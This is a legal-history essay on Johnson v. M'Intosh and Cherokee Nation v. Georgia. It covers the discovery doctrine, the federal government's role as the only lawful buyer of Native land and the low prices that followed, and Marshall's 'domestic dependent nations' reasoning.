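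An American who buys a house in France is in much the same position. If the French government annuls the sale, he can challenge the decision in France, but an Illinois court cannot give him the house.

Marshall thought something like this had happened here. The Illinois and Piankeshaws had been at war with the United States, which gave them the right to annul grants to American citizens. After the sales, they had gone on using the land as their own, and then ceded it in treaties that did not reserve the companies' share. From this he drew "a fair presumption" that they considered the old deeds void (p. 594). Harper had left these treaties out of the agreed facts, but Marshall relied on them in ruling against Harper's clients.

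The presumption is open to question. The nations were much reduced by then (the Illinois had perhaps 500 people left in 1800), and a treaty might be silent about a thirty-year-old deed only because federal negotiators wrote it. Kades points out that Marshall knew the companies had no Native court in which to sue. But this ground is sounder legal reasoning than the argument from discovery. It treats a Native nation as a government with its own land law, whose decisions foreign courts must accept. It also lets a court decide the case without relying on conquest, describing Native people as "savages", or ruling on who held the fee.

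Marshall cited the Proclamation of 1763 as "an additional objection" to the companies' title (p. 594). The companies had argued that the King lacked the power to forbid purchases by proclamation. Marshall answered that the colonies had never denied the Crown's power to restrain encroachments on Indian land (p. 597).

### Holding and dicta

A court's holding is what it had to decide to reach its judgment, and later courts must follow it. Anything else the court says about the law is dicta, which later courts may follow or ignore. Everybody accepts the narrowest holding of *Johnson*, which is that American courts will not enforce, against a person with a federal patent, a title that private buyers acquired from a Native nation without government approval.

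Kades thinks the most glaring gap in writing about the case is that scholars have not identified the decision's legal basis. Marshall gave three grounds, each sufficient to defeat the companies, and lawyers usually treat every such ground as a holding. The rule that a Native nation could not pass good title to a private buyer is therefore a holding. The statement that the government already owned the soil is harder to classify. Marshall used it as a step in his reasoning, but the companies would also have lost if the Crown had held only a right of pre-emption.

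Other passages are plainly dicta. Nobody in the case claimed that the United States had extinguished Indian title by conquest, so the Court did not need to say that it could. Nor was anyone trying to evict a Native nation, so the comparison with a lease, the part of the opinion most useful to Native defendants, was also unnecessary to the decision. The source of the rule is unclear. Marshall cited few precedents and no clause of the Constitution, and relied on long practice that he considered unchallenged. A rule based on practice is custom or common law, which Congress could have changed by statute.

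Marshall said much more than he needed to, since the Proclamation would have been a short route to the same judgment. Virginia law would not have been as direct, because the colony's ban on private purchases seems to have lapsed before the companies bought, and Marshall refused to apply its 1779 act retroactively. According to Legal History Blog, Banner and Robertson both think he wanted to protect state grants of land still in Native hands. The opinion gives this view some support, since Marshall cited with approval Virginia's 1779 decision to open a land office for Kentucky, "every acre of which" Indians then claimed and possessed (p. 586). The ruling that the state held the fee made the deeds of buyers at that office good, which a ruling limited to the Proclamation would not have done.

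Contemporaries liked the result. *Niles' Register*, a national newspaper, gave the opinion a full column and praised it as luminous. History on Trial's *The Literature of Justification* reports that later defenders, beginning with the Indian-law scholar Felix Cohen, saw a brilliant compromise between the political pressure to take Native land and the immorality of destroying its inhabitants. The opinion partly supports this view. McIntosh's lawyers had asked the Court to hold that Native nations had no property in the soil at all, but Marshall insisted that "their right of possession has never been questioned" (p. 603), and the opinion did not oblige any nation to sell. But the Native people whose land was at issue had no lawyer in the case, so the compromise reflected only the interests of two groups of white landowners and Marshall's own conscience.

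### Owners or occupants?

Watson distinguishes four positions a legal system could take on Native land after colonization. Native nations could own the land and sell it to anyone, or own it but have only one permitted buyer. They could also possess land that the colonizing government owned, or have no rights to it. American courts have rejected the first and last positions, and the argument over *Johnson* is about the middle two.

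Another law professor, Michael Blumm, argues in *Why Aboriginal Title is a Fee Simple Absolute* (2011) that the decision is better read as leaving Native nations with the fee simple in their ancestral land, subject to the federal government's right of pre-emption. On this reading, the nations kept all the rights of an owner except the right to choose their buyer.

Parts of the opinion support reading the discoverer's right as only a right to buy the land. Marshall first described it as the sole right of acquiring the soil from the natives (p. 573), which implies that the discoverer did not already own the soil. He wrote that when Britain gave up the country west of the Mississippi in 1763, it surrendered its right to acquire that country, and any later attempt to buy it from the Indians would have been an invasion of French territory (pp. 583–584). In the act that he quoted, Virginia claimed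 only an "exclusive right of preemption" (p. 585).

Watson would prefer Blumm's reading to be the law but thinks the Court did not adopt it. He and Robertson read *Johnson* as taking ownership from Native nations at discovery and leaving them possession. Most of the text supports their reading. Marshall wrote of the government's "clear title", its "absolute ultimate title" and its "complete ultimate title", each time burdened only by occupancy (pp. 585, 592, 603), and on page 588 he expressly denied that Indians could have an absolute title. In his summary, Blumm alternates between claiming that the decision is better interpreted his way and claiming that the discovery doctrine should have been interpreted that way. The second claim is much stronger. In 1832 Marshall gave a narrower account of discovery, closer to Blumm's.

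The two readings have different practical consequences. On Watson's reading, someone who bought land from the government while a Native nation still lived there got the fee at once, while on Blumm's the buyer got only a hope that the nation would sell. A government that seizes land a nation owns has taken the nation's property, but if the nation has only a right of occupancy, the government can say that it is clearing a burden from land it already owned.

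Watson lists about a dozen interests to which judges and scholars have compared Indian title, from a tenancy at sufferance to a full fee simple, and concludes that every comparison eventually fails. He also sees a tactical reason to admit that the Court adopted the harsher view: a doctrine so hard to defend will be easier to get repudiated. In Illinois, though, the federal government had acted as if Blumm were right, buying the land from the Kaskaskias and the Piankeshaws before selling to McIntosh.

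## One lawful buyer and the price of land

*Johnson v. M'Intosh* confirmed that a Native nation had only one lawful buyer for its land, though it did not oblige any nation to sell. Colonial governments, the Crown and Congress had made similar rules for well over a century, so prices did not suddenly fall in 1823. Native nations had long objected to these rules. In August 1793 federal commissioners told the confederated nations of the Northwest that Britain had ceded to the United States its exclusive right to buy their land. The nations replied that they had never agreed to any such right and could sell to whomever they pleased: "we have never parted with such a power". This was a good answer to the legal argument, but the nations still had no other buyer.

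Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the rule lasted because it made Native land cheap. He calls the process "efficient expropriation", meaning efficient for the colonizers alone. He argues against two other explanations, that American policy was basically benevolent and that it was deliberately genocidal. A benevolent government would have let the Native nations look for a better price, and one bent on extermination would have had little reason to leave them any rights in the land. On his account, officials chose whatever mix of purchase, pressure and force cost them least.

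### A tract with several buyers, and with one

Suppose a tract is worth $1,000 to the nation that lives on it and $10,000 to settlers, who would farm it more intensively. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and the price determines how they divide the $9,000 difference. If several land companies may buy, one that offers $2,000 will lose to one that offers $3,000, and they will keep outbidding each other until the price nears $10,000 and almost no profit is left. The nation then gets nearly the whole gain without having to bargain well.

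If the government is the only buyer, nobody will outbid its $2,000, but the nation is the only seller and can hold out too. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly, and their theory does not predict where the price will settle. Two equally good bargainers might split the difference at $5,500. Barring other buyers therefore lowers the price, but it does not explain why the price should fall close to $1,000.

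The government can lower the price further by waiting. It sells the land next door, settlers clear that land and hunt across the boundary, and in a few years the deer are gone. The tract is now worth only $400 to the nation. If the government has other land to sell in the meantime, and the nation needs supplies before winter, they may agree on $500. The nation does better by selling than by refusing, but it gets only half of what the land was worth to it before the settlers came. Kades compares this to a factory owner whose smoke ruins the farm he wants to buy. Unlike the nations, the farmer could sue for the damage.

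Officials expected this. Washington wrote in 1783 that the Indians would retreat as settlement advanced and would be "as ready to sell, as we are to buy". William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, reported in 1801 that Kentuckians crossed the Ohio every autumn to hunt on Indian land, and that one white hunter destroyed more game than five Indians. In 1809, while negotiating for land on the Wabash, he pointed out to the sellers that it had little game left. These nations also farmed, but as the deer disappeared they lost much of their meat and the skins they traded for guns and cloth. Disease also weakened them. In 1793 American officials had to cancel talks with the Wabash nations because smallpox had killed many of the principal chiefs.

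In Kades's own numerical example, two buyers want two tracts, which they can resell for $3 an acre. If they agree to bid low, each gets one tract for two cents an acre and makes $2.98. If they bid against each other, each pays a dollar and makes $2. But if only one breaks the agreement, that buyer gets both tracts and makes $4. Each is therefore tempted to cheat, which benefits the seller. This is the prisoners' dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain by cooperating have reason not to. A rule that only the government can buy removes the temptation. It is also easy to enforce, since a court need only refuse to recognize the private buyer's deed, as Marshall's Court did.

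This argument's weak point is that nobody knows what lawful competitors would have paid. The companies in *Johnson* gave goods worth $55,000 for about 43,000 square miles, roughly a fifth of a cent an acre, which is no better than the government's worst prices. Kades answers that the companies had no rivals for those tracts and that large profits would have attracted some. They were also buying a title that the Crown had forbidden them to acquire, and buyers pay less for a doubtful title. Both points are plausible, but the dollar an acre in his example is still a guess.

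### What the government paid

Kades estimates that Native nations east of the Mississippi usually got less than two cents an acre from the federal government. Henry Dearborn, Jefferson's Secretary of War, wrote in 1805 that the usual price had not exceeded one cent. Prices for particular treaties are harder to state because much of the payment came as annuities, fixed sums paid every year. The table values a permanent annuity at the amount that would yield it at 6 percent interest, so $1,000 a year counts as about $16,700. The acreages are approximate.

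| Treaty | Land ceded | Main payments | Price per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaskaskia, 1803 | 8 million acres | $1,000 a year, about $1,600 in other sums | under ¼ cent |
| Choctaw (Mount Dexter), 1805 | 4.1 million acres | $50,500, and $3,000 a year | 2½ cents |
| Delaware, Miami and others (Fort Wayne), 1809 | nearly 3 million acres | goods and annuities | 2 cents |
| Chickasaw, 1818 | 8 million acres | $20,000 a year for 15 years | 4 cents, before allowing for delay |

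The Kaskaskias were a few families with many enemies, and part of what they received was a promise of protection. The Chickasaws, a much stronger nation, received more.

From 1796 the government charged settlers at least $2 an acre. In 1820 Congress lowered the minimum to $1.25, in cash, for a plot of at least 80 acres. A settler could then buy an 80-acre farm for $100. At two cents an acre, the government had paid $1.60 for that land.

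That comparison makes the business look more profitable than it was. The government bought land by the million acres and sold it in small surveyed plots, often many years later, and it sometimes paid two or three nations for the same land. Kades replies that selling the land cost little. In Indiana the government spent about $90,000 on surveys, salaries and land commissioners up to the War of 1812, about as much as the Vincennes land office took in during its first five months of sales. His figure leaves out the army, and the war that ended at Fallen Timbers cost far more than $90,000. Even so, two cents plus any reasonable allowance for expenses would still not be a large share of $1.25.

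### Jefferson's policy

Jefferson, by then president, described the policy in a private letter, *To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803*. He expected the loss of game to turn the nations to farming, after which they would exchange forest they no longer needed for tools. To encourage these exchanges, the government would expand its trading houses, which sold goods at cost and would drive private traders out of business. Jefferson would be "glad to see the good and influential individuals among them run in debt", because people whose debts exceed what they can pay "become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". The plan depended on getting these leaders to sell the nation's land to settle their personal debts.

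Jefferson also wrote that the government should treat the nations liberally and protect them from wrongs by its own citizens. He hoped they would eventually become citizens, which he thought would be the happiest outcome for them, though he accepted that they might move across the Mississippi instead. He wanted their affection, and as for their fear, he presumed they could see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If any tribe went to war, he thought the United States should seize all its land and drive the tribe across the Mississippi as an example to others.

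Jefferson was in a hurry because he expected France to occupy New Orleans. Once the Native nations hoped for French protection, he warned, they would "immediately stiffen against cessions of lands". He evidently understood that a rival power could drive up the price of land. That April, France sold Louisiana to the United States, and in August Harrison bought the Kaskaskias' land. Jefferson had also heard that only one Peoria chief survived, and he proposed to make the man comfortable for life in return for a deed to his people's country. He was misinformed, since the Peorias signed a treaty of their own in 1818.

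Jefferson told Harrison to keep all this from the Indians. He wrote that they should "see only the present age of their history" for their own tranquillity. He may have been sincere about their welfare, but he was planning a series of purchases in which the sellers would not know what the buyer intended to do next.

### Debts, annuities, signatures and threats

The Choctaw treaty of 1805 shows how debt could lead a nation to cede land. Of the $50,500 that the government agreed to pay, $48,000 went to the nation's creditors, chiefly a British trading firm at Pensacola. Private traders had extended the credit, whereas Jefferson hoped to create such debts through the federal trading houses. The treaty also gave three principal chiefs $500 each and an annuity for as long as they held office.

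Annuities suited a government that was short of cash, since the sellers were in effect lending it most of the price. They also gave the government power over the sellers, because a nation that had sold land once could lose income if it refused to sell again. Emilie Connolly's *Vested Interests* shows that federal officials kept most of the money under their own control as trustee, managing it on the nations' behalf, and made later payments depend on compliance. She calls this "fiduciary colonialism". The government first paid mainly in goods and later in coin. Later still, it invested some of the purchase money and paid out the interest, and some of those investments financed public works that brought in more settlers.

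Connolly finds that the annuities nevertheless helped sustain Native nations. In Michigan, some communities saved their annuities and bought land at the federal sales, which helped them stay when officials wanted them to move west.

Officials could also choose whom to buy from. Harrison's predecessor as governor, Arthur St. Clair, had orders to buy land in southern Illinois but could not find a nation with clear title to it. Harrison did not insist on clear title. In 1804 he wanted land in southern Indiana that both the Delawares and the Piankeshaws claimed and neither would sell. He got the Delawares to sign first, and the Piankeshaws, who feared losing the land without payment, signed less than two weeks later. Little Turtle, a Miami leader who had opposed any cession in 1803, dropped his opposition after Harrison granted him a special annuity. Federal negotiators routinely offered Native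 leaders secret payments, although under American law an agent who accepts one from the other side has betrayed the person he represents. In 1835 federal negotiators concluded the Treaty of New Echota with a minority of the Cherokees.

Kades attributes much of the government's success to its negotiators' experience. Harrison made thirteen treaties in twelve years, and Lewis Cass, the governor of Michigan Territory, made twenty-two between 1814 and 1832. A leading chief might negotiate two or three in his life.

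Some nations knew the market and asked for a proper price. At Fort Wayne in 1809 the Miamis complained that white people always bought their land for less than its value, and said they would sell only for what Americans charged one another. Harrison threatened to "extinguish the council fire", meaning to end peaceful relations, and they eventually signed. When the Choctaws resisted at Doak's Stand in 1820, Andrew Jackson threatened to make war on them and destroy the nation. James Gadsden, who negotiated with the Seminoles in 1823, later admitted that their treaty was "in a degree a treaty of imposition", because they would not have agreed unless they believed that the United States could and would compel them.

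### Why buy at all?

Even when the government was willing to make such threats, it usually paid for land because wars were expensive. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the government is sure it could conquer the $10,000 tract in a war costing $6,000. It will then prefer to buy at any price below $6,000. If the nation also expects to lose, it is better off accepting almost any payment than fighting. The possibility of war thus lowers both the most the government will pay and the least the nation will accept, even if no war takes place.

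The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain when Americans bought land and when they fought for it. According to a summary of their findings reproduced in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared while treaty-making stopped. Anderson and McChesney attribute the change to who paid for the fighting. Early settlers usually had to fight for themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had reason to look for a peaceful settlement. The standing army raised for the Mexican War in the 1840s passed the cost to taxpayers elsewhere, and its officers needed wars for their budgets and promotions. Anderson estimated by regression in a later book that the Mexican War brought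 a sudden increase of almost eleven battles a year, as Birzer (2017) reports in *Terry Anderson’s Sovereign Nations or Reservations*.

The army may not fully explain the large change in the numbers. The Mexican War also added an enormous territory with many nations that had never dealt with the United States, and settlers and railways soon followed. Treaties disappeared because Congress ended treaty-making by statute in 1871.

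A count of treaties also doesn't show how many were free bargains. It would include the Treaty of Fort Jackson (1814), in which Jackson made the Creeks give up more than 20 million acres after defeating part of the nation in war. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020), another economic study, treats relations as coercive even where there was no open war. Kades accepts that the United States took few acres by direct force, but he rejects the choice between raid and trade because officials used a range of methods between the two.

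### Fraud and frontier wars

The usual defence of the rule is that it prevented fraud and the wars that fraud could start. New York's constitution of 1777 justified its own ban on private purchases by citing the "dangerous discontents and animosities" that dishonest land contracts had caused. The argument has some force, because a Philadelphia merchant could profit from buying land from a chief who had no authority to sell it, while any reprisals fell on frontier families who had nothing to do with the sale. Private buyers could be dishonest, as the council at Big Tree had shown, and overlapping private deeds would have led to years of litigation.

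But a government can supervise sales to prevent fraud without being the only buyer. Kades suggests that the government could have made private buyers negotiate at federal posts and prove that their purchases were fair, or that it could have auctioned the land itself and passed on the money after deducting its expenses. The United States did something close to this under the Treaty of Pontotoc Creek (1832), in which it agreed to survey and sell the Chickasaws' remaining land like other public land and to credit them with the net proceeds. The Chickasaws agreed under pressure, after Mississippi had extended its laws over them, and they had to leave. They still received far more per acre than they had in 1818.

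The rule was a weak protection against fraud when the one permitted buyer was itself bribing chiefs. It could keep the peace only if the government also kept settlers off land that the nations had not sold. An act of 1807 allowed the president to use troops against squatters, but presidents rarely did. In 1830 Congress let squatters on public land buy their plots at the minimum price before anyone else could bid. The government thus excluded rival buyers much more reliably than it did intruders, who were at least as likely to start a war.

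### How voluntary were the sales?

Felix Cohen, who admired Marshall's compromise, wrote in 1947 that the price had satisfied the Indians except in a very few cases of military duress. Some sellers did get what they wanted, and nations sometimes refused to sell for years. But a seller judges a price against what will happen if he refuses it. A nation that turned down an offer might see a neighbour sell the same land, lose its game to approaching settlers, or face an army. Few of the sales were voluntary in the sense that the seller could have refused and gone on living as before.

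Nations varied in how freely they could refuse to sell. In 1793 the northwestern nations could refuse outright because they had recently destroyed an American army and had British support. After 1815 the British no longer offered serious help to nations inside the United States, and refusing became much more dangerous. In 1825 federal negotiators bribed a Creek faction led by William McIntosh (no known relation of the defendant in *Johnson*) to sell the nation's land in Georgia. The Creek government executed him for treason and persuaded the federal government to set the treaty aside, but within a year its own leaders had agreed to give up most of the same land. The Cherokee National Council had resolved in 1822 to sell no more land at any price, and in 1829 it put into writing the law that punished unauthorized sales with death.

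## Cherokee Nation v. Georgia, 1831

In 1802 Georgia ceded its western territory, including the Yazoo country, to the United States. In return, the federal government agreed to extinguish Indian title in the rest of the state "as soon as it can be done peaceably and upon reasonable terms". It could not keep this promise because the Cherokees refused to sell more land. Georgia grew tired of waiting and passed laws abolishing the Cherokee government. The Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop the state, but in March 1831 the Court dismissed the suit without deciding whether the laws were valid. Marshall suggested that the Cherokees were not a foreign state but a "domestic dependent nation", a term American law still uses.

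### The Cherokee republic and Georgia's laws

The Cherokees lived in the southern Appalachians, on land within the borders claimed by Georgia and three other states. They farmed, kept livestock and ran schools. According to the National Archives, the institutions they created in less than ten years included a supreme court, a new capital, and a printing office with its own newspaper. In July 1827 their delegates adopted a constitution modelled on that of the United States, and the newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, printed it the next February. The Cherokee constitution set up a two-house legislature, an executive and courts. Free men aged eighteen or over could vote, except those who were Black.

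The first article of the Cherokee constitution fixed the Nation's boundaries, which were to remain "unalterably the same". The land was the common property of the Nation. Each citizen owned the house he had built and the fields he had cleared, which the constitution called improvements, but he could not sell them to the United States or to a state. A citizen who moved away and joined another country lost his rights in the Nation. In English property law, the Nation held something like the fee, and each household had a secure right to occupy its farm. The article also made it harder for federal negotiators to buy the country piecemeal from its inhabitants.

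Prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in 1828. That December, Georgia passed the first of the statutes collected in GAGenWeb's *Georgia Legislative Acts*, which divided the part of the Cherokee country inside Georgia among five counties and declared Cherokee law void from June 1830. A longer act of December 1829 kept that date and required the state's courts to treat Cherokee laws "as if the same had never existed". No Cherokee could testify in a case involving a white person, unless the white person lived in the Nation. If a white Georgian from outside the Nation stole a Cherokee's cattle, neither the owner nor his Cherokee neighbours could testify against him.

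Much of Georgia's 1829 act concerned land sales. Anyone who used Cherokee law to deter a chief from ceding land faced four to six years of hard labour. The Cherokee Nation's own penalty for selling its territory was death, but under the act anyone who carried it out was guilty of murder and would hang.

In December 1830 Georgia's legislature declared that the state owned the gold mines and set a penalty of four years' hard labour for anyone, Cherokee or white, who dug there without permission. It ordered ninety-six district surveyors to divide the Cherokee country into lots of 160 acres, which the state would give to Georgians by lottery. Each Cherokee household could stay, for the time being, on the lots where its improvements stood. Other acts made future contracts with Cherokees void as far as the Cherokees were concerned, and required white people living among them to get a licence from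 the governor.

Andrew Jackson, president since March 1829, did not intervene. The Indian Removal Act, which Congress passed in May 1830, let him offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The exchange was formally voluntary, and under a proviso nothing in the act authorized violating existing treaties. One of these, the 1791 Treaty of Holston, guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not ceded. When they asked Jackson to honour it, he replied that he had "no power to protect them against the laws of Georgia". According to the ethnologist James Mooney, the government had paid the Cherokees' annuity to their national treasury, which spent it on schools and the press. Jackson had it divided among individuals instead, who were due 42 cents each.

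### Corn Tassel

The Nation hired William Wirt, who had been Attorney General of the United States from 1817 to 1829. In *Opinion on the right of the state of Georgia*, Wirt argued that the Cherokees were a sovereign state outside Georgia's jurisdiction. According to EBSCO's account of the dispute, he saw his first chance to test this argument in court when Georgia arrested a Cherokee named George Tassel, or Corn Tassel, for killing another Cherokee inside the Nation.

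Tassel's lawyer objected that Georgia had no jurisdiction. The state then had no supreme court, so the trial judge referred the objection to a meeting of Georgia's superior court judges. Their opinion, *State v. Tassels* (1830), quotes *Johnson v. M'Intosh* at length and relies heavily on it. From *Johnson* and *Fletcher v. Peck* the judges took the rule that Georgia owned the fee in all Cherokee land within its limits, and they reasoned that a state which owns territory must also govern it. They cited the old maxim that a landowner's title reaches down to the centre of the earth and up to the heavens, and asked what could then limit the state's jurisdiction. They thought the Cherokees, if sovereign, would be the first sovereign state in history that "did not hold an acre of land in fee".

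This confuses owning land with governing it. A state can own land that another state governs. Under an agreement of 1786, Massachusetts held the pre-emption right to the Seneca country, while New York had the right to govern it. Marshall had written in *Johnson* that the nations' sovereignty was "necessarily diminished", but he had not said that it was gone or that whoever held the fee could make laws for the people living there.

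On the treaties, the judges argued that Congress had never formally declared war on an Indian tribe, that tribes were therefore not proper objects of a declaration of war, and that a people who could not be an object of war could not be an object of treaties. Georgia had left the Cherokees alone for fifty years, they said, because Indians had been too savage to live under the laws of a civilized state. Since the Cherokees now said that they had become civilized, the judges reasoned that this obstacle was gone. On this reasoning, the Cherokees had no right to govern themselves before they had a regular government, only Georgia's permission, which they lost when they formed one.

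The Hall County court sentenced Tassel to death. Wirt appealed, and Marshall issued a writ of error, which orders a lower court to send up its record for review. Governor George Gilmer told the legislature that he would disregard the writ and resist any attempt to enforce it. His message appears in the Frederick Town Herald's *George Tassel Convicted, 1832*, whose title gives the wrong year. On 22 December 1830 the legislators resolved that Georgia would never "become a party" to the case and had orders sent to the sheriff by express. Tassel was executed two days later. The Cherokee Phoenix's *Georgia and the Indians* pointed out that the dispute would have reached the Supreme Court in the regular way if Georgia had obeyed the writ.

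### Why the Cherokees sued as a foreign state

Wirt had already drafted a second suit, and the Nation served it on Governor Gilmer on 27 December, three days after the hanging. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Cherokee Nation Cases (1831-1832)*, Wirt had considered suing for trespass, but Georgia's courts were unlikely to be sympathetic, and a case in the lower federal courts might have involved Jackson or his cabinet. The Cherokees also believed that Georgia was deliberately keeping its prosecutions from reaching the final judgment that a defendant needed to appeal to the Supreme Court.

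The remaining route was the Supreme Court's original jurisdiction, its power to hear certain cases first instead of on appeal. Article III of the Constitution gives the Court this power when a state is a party. But only certain plaintiffs may sue a state, and the Eleventh Amendment had barred most private people from doing so in federal court. Another state of the Union or a foreign state could sue Georgia. The Cherokee Nation was plainly not a state of the Union, so Wirt had to show that it was a foreign state.

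In the bill that opened the suit, as summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's report, the Cherokee Nation attacked the discovery rule directly. It said England's claim to Georgia rested on a ship whose crew had sailed along the coast some 250 years earlier and "looked upon the face of that coast" without landing. The Nation argued that, at most, discovery gave the first European power the exclusive right among Europeans to buy from the Native owners, and that the Native nations had never agreed even to that. This reading of discovery was close to Justice Johnson's in *Fletcher*, and Blumm later defended it.

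The bill also claimed that Georgia's laws violated the federal act of 1802, which regulated dealings with Indians, and federal treaties, which the Constitution makes supreme over state law. It called the treaties contracts, which the Contract Clause forbids states to impair. The Court had struck down a Georgia law under that clause in *Fletcher*. The bill also described what had happened to the Cherokees who had already moved west. They had settled on the Arkansas River with the president's encouragement, and in 1828 the government required them to move again.

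John Ross, the principal chief, signed the bill. In it, the Cherokee Nation asked for an injunction, a court order forbidding Georgia and its officers, from the governor to the constables, to enforce the state's laws in Cherokee country. Georgia sent no lawyer to oppose the request.

### Marshall's opinion

Marshall gave the decision on 18 March. He began by saying that "if courts were permitted to indulge their sympathies", it would be hard to imagine a case better calculated to excite them (p. 15). He then considered whether the Court could hear the case.

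Marshall accepted the first half of Wirt's argument, that the Cherokees were a state, meaning a distinct political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself" (p. 16). The United States had made treaties with them and held them responsible for breaking them, and the courts had to follow the other branches of government on such a question. This conclusion contradicted the Georgia judges' opinion, which Marshall did not mention.

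Wirt next argued that individual Cherokees were aliens, so a state composed of them had to be a foreign state. Marshall called this argument "imposing" but rejected it. He wrote that nations owing no common allegiance are ordinarily foreign to each other, but that the relation of the Indians to the United States was unlike any other (p. 16). Their territory lay inside the United States on every map. In their treaties they had accepted American protection and given the United States the sole right to regulate their trade. The Treaty of Hopewell (1785) let the Cherokees send a deputy to Congress. Other countries would regard an attempt to buy Indian land or form an alliance with the tribes as an invasion of American territory. Marshall therefore doubted that the tribes were foreign nations in the strict sense, and wrote that they "may, more correctly, perhaps, be denominated domestic dependent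 nations" (p. 17).

Marshall introduced the now-familiar phrase tentatively, writing that the tribes "may, more correctly, perhaps, be denominated domestic dependent nations." He needed a name for something that was neither a foreign state nor a state of the Union, and "perhaps" suggests that he was not sure he had found it.

Marshall's best argument came from the Constitution's commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign nations, and among the several States, and with the Indian tribes". If tribes had been foreign nations, he reasoned, the drafters would not have needed to name them separately, or would have written "foreign nations, including the Indian tribes" (pp. 18–19). He found no reason to think that the same drafters used "foreign" more broadly in the article on the courts.

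Marshall reasoned that tribes were not foreign nations because the commerce clause lists the two separately. This is a reasonable way to read a legal text, but it goes a little too far, because the categories could overlap. In 1787 many tribes lived beyond the Mississippi, in territory that Spain claimed. They were Indian tribes under the clause and also foreign to the United States on any definition. Marshall's own holding covered only tribes "within the United States".

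Marshall also made a weaker historical argument. He wrote that when the Constitution was framed, the idea of going to an American court had perhaps never entered the mind of an Indian or a tribe, whose appeal "was to the tomahawk, or to the Government" (p. 18). But the Mohegans had pursued a land claim against Connecticut for some seventy years before the Revolution, first before royal commissioners and then in London. William Samuel Johnson, one of Connecticut's lawyers in that dispute, later signed the Constitution.

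Marshall concluded that an Indian nation within the United States was not a foreign state and could not maintain the action. He then raised a "serious additional objection", that the bill asked the Court to control Georgia's legislature and restrain its physical force, which came too close to exercising political power. Marshall expressly left this objection undecided because the first point had disposed of the case, although the Bill of Rights Institute's *A Deep Stain on the American Character* presents it as something the Court decided. He added that the Court might decide the "mere question of right" to the land "in a proper case with proper parties" (p. 20).

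### A title independent of Cherokee consent

Right after calling the tribes domestic dependent nations, Marshall wrote that they occupied "a territory to which we assert a title independent of their will". That title would "take effect in point of possession when their right of possession ceases" (p. 17).

This puts the United States in the position of Ames, who owns the leased farm and is waiting for Brown to leave. The Cherokees had not granted the title and could not cancel it by refusing to sell. But two sentences earlier, Marshall had called their right to the land "unquestionable" until they gave it up by "a voluntary cession". In *Johnson* he had said that the government could extinguish the right of occupancy by purchase or conquest, whereas here he mentioned only consent. On these terms, the United States owned the land but could not use it until the Cherokees chose to leave, which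 they might never do.

An owner who gains nothing until the occupant decides to leave has a strong reason to make staying unpleasant. Under ordinary property law, if the owner turns off the occupant's water and drives cattle through his corn, the occupant can get a court to stop him. The Cherokees were asking for much the same protection against Georgia, which would receive the land if they left. Marshall's opinion confirmed that they had the right to stay but held that they could not ask the Supreme Court to protect it.

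Marshall wrote that "we assert" title to Cherokee land, which reports the claim without quite endorsing it. In *Johnson*, no Native nation had been in court to dispute the claim. The Cherokees had now disputed it in detail, and Marshall did not answer them. He used the assertion as one of his signs that they were not a foreign nation. It is poor evidence of that, because the United States and Britain were foreign to each other in 1831 even though both asserted title to the same part of northern Maine.

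### Ward and guardian

Marshall added that the Cherokees were "in a state of pupilage" until their right of possession ended, and that their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". He said they looked to the government for protection, relied on "its kindness and its power", and addressed the president as their Great Father (p. 17). The form of address is weak evidence of such a relation, because Cherokee families traced descent through the mother, and a father had much less authority over his children than an American father did.

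A ward is a person, usually a child, whose affairs the law entrusts to somebody else. Marshall said only that the Cherokees' position resembled a ward's, and the comparison does capture the treaties' promise of protection, but it fits badly in other respects. A guardian must manage the ward's property for the ward's benefit and may not claim it as his own or make himself its only permitted buyer. The United States claimed title to the Cherokees' land and was its only lawful buyer. A guardian's authority also ends when the ward grows up, and if he neglects his duties, a court can replace him or let someone else sue on the ward's behalf. The Court provided no such substitute for the United States, although the president had refused to protect the Cherokees.

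Georgia had used the word "pupilage" against the Cherokees a few months earlier, in the Tassel case. Its prosecutor took the idea from the New York jurist James Kent, and the judges adopted it, concluding that no treaty could give people in that condition the power of self-government. Marshall did not draw that conclusion, having just held that the Cherokees governed themselves. He also made the United States their guardian, which left no obvious role for Georgia. But he did not say what a guardian could do if its ward disagreed, and later courts treated wardship as a source of federal power.

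### Johnson and Baldwin

The justices divided four to two on whether the Cherokees were a foreign state, but the four in the majority did not agree with one another.

| Justice | Are the Cherokees a state? | A foreign state? | Could a court grant relief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, with McLean | Yes | No | Perhaps on title to land, in another case |
| Johnson | Doubtful, and not a sovereign one | No | No |
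| Baldwin | No | No | Did not consider it |
| Thompson, with Story | Yes | Yes | Yes, to protect property |

When Marshall wrote that "a majority of the judges" thought the Cherokees were a state, he must have been counting the two dissenters, because Johnson and Baldwin, who also voted to dismiss the case, disagreed with him on this point.

William Johnson had written in 1810 that the nations west of Georgia were independent and owned their soil. He now described the Cherokees at Hopewell as "a band of hunters" occupying whatever territory the United States chose to allot them (p. 24), and did not explain the change. He conceded that their present government was among "the most approved forms", but thought the president would have to recognize it before a court could. He argued that Georgia's conduct, as the bill described it, amounted to invasion, for which the remedy was war or diplomacy.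 He compared it to Maine sending its magistrates into New Brunswick (p. 29).

Johnson was unusually frank about the right of pre-emption. He wrote that hunters would go elsewhere when game ran out, so a right to buy their land "bore within itself the promise" of getting it. Farmers would stay, so the more settled the Cherokees became, the less Georgia's right was worth, and a fully settled Cherokee nation would destroy its value permanently (p. 23). Jefferson had expected farming to lead to more land sales. It did for a time, but by 1819 the Cherokees had sold all the land they felt they could spare. Johnson treated the result as a reason to doubt that the United States had ever meant them to become a state, but it was at least as good a reason to protect them, since they had done what the government had encouraged them to do.

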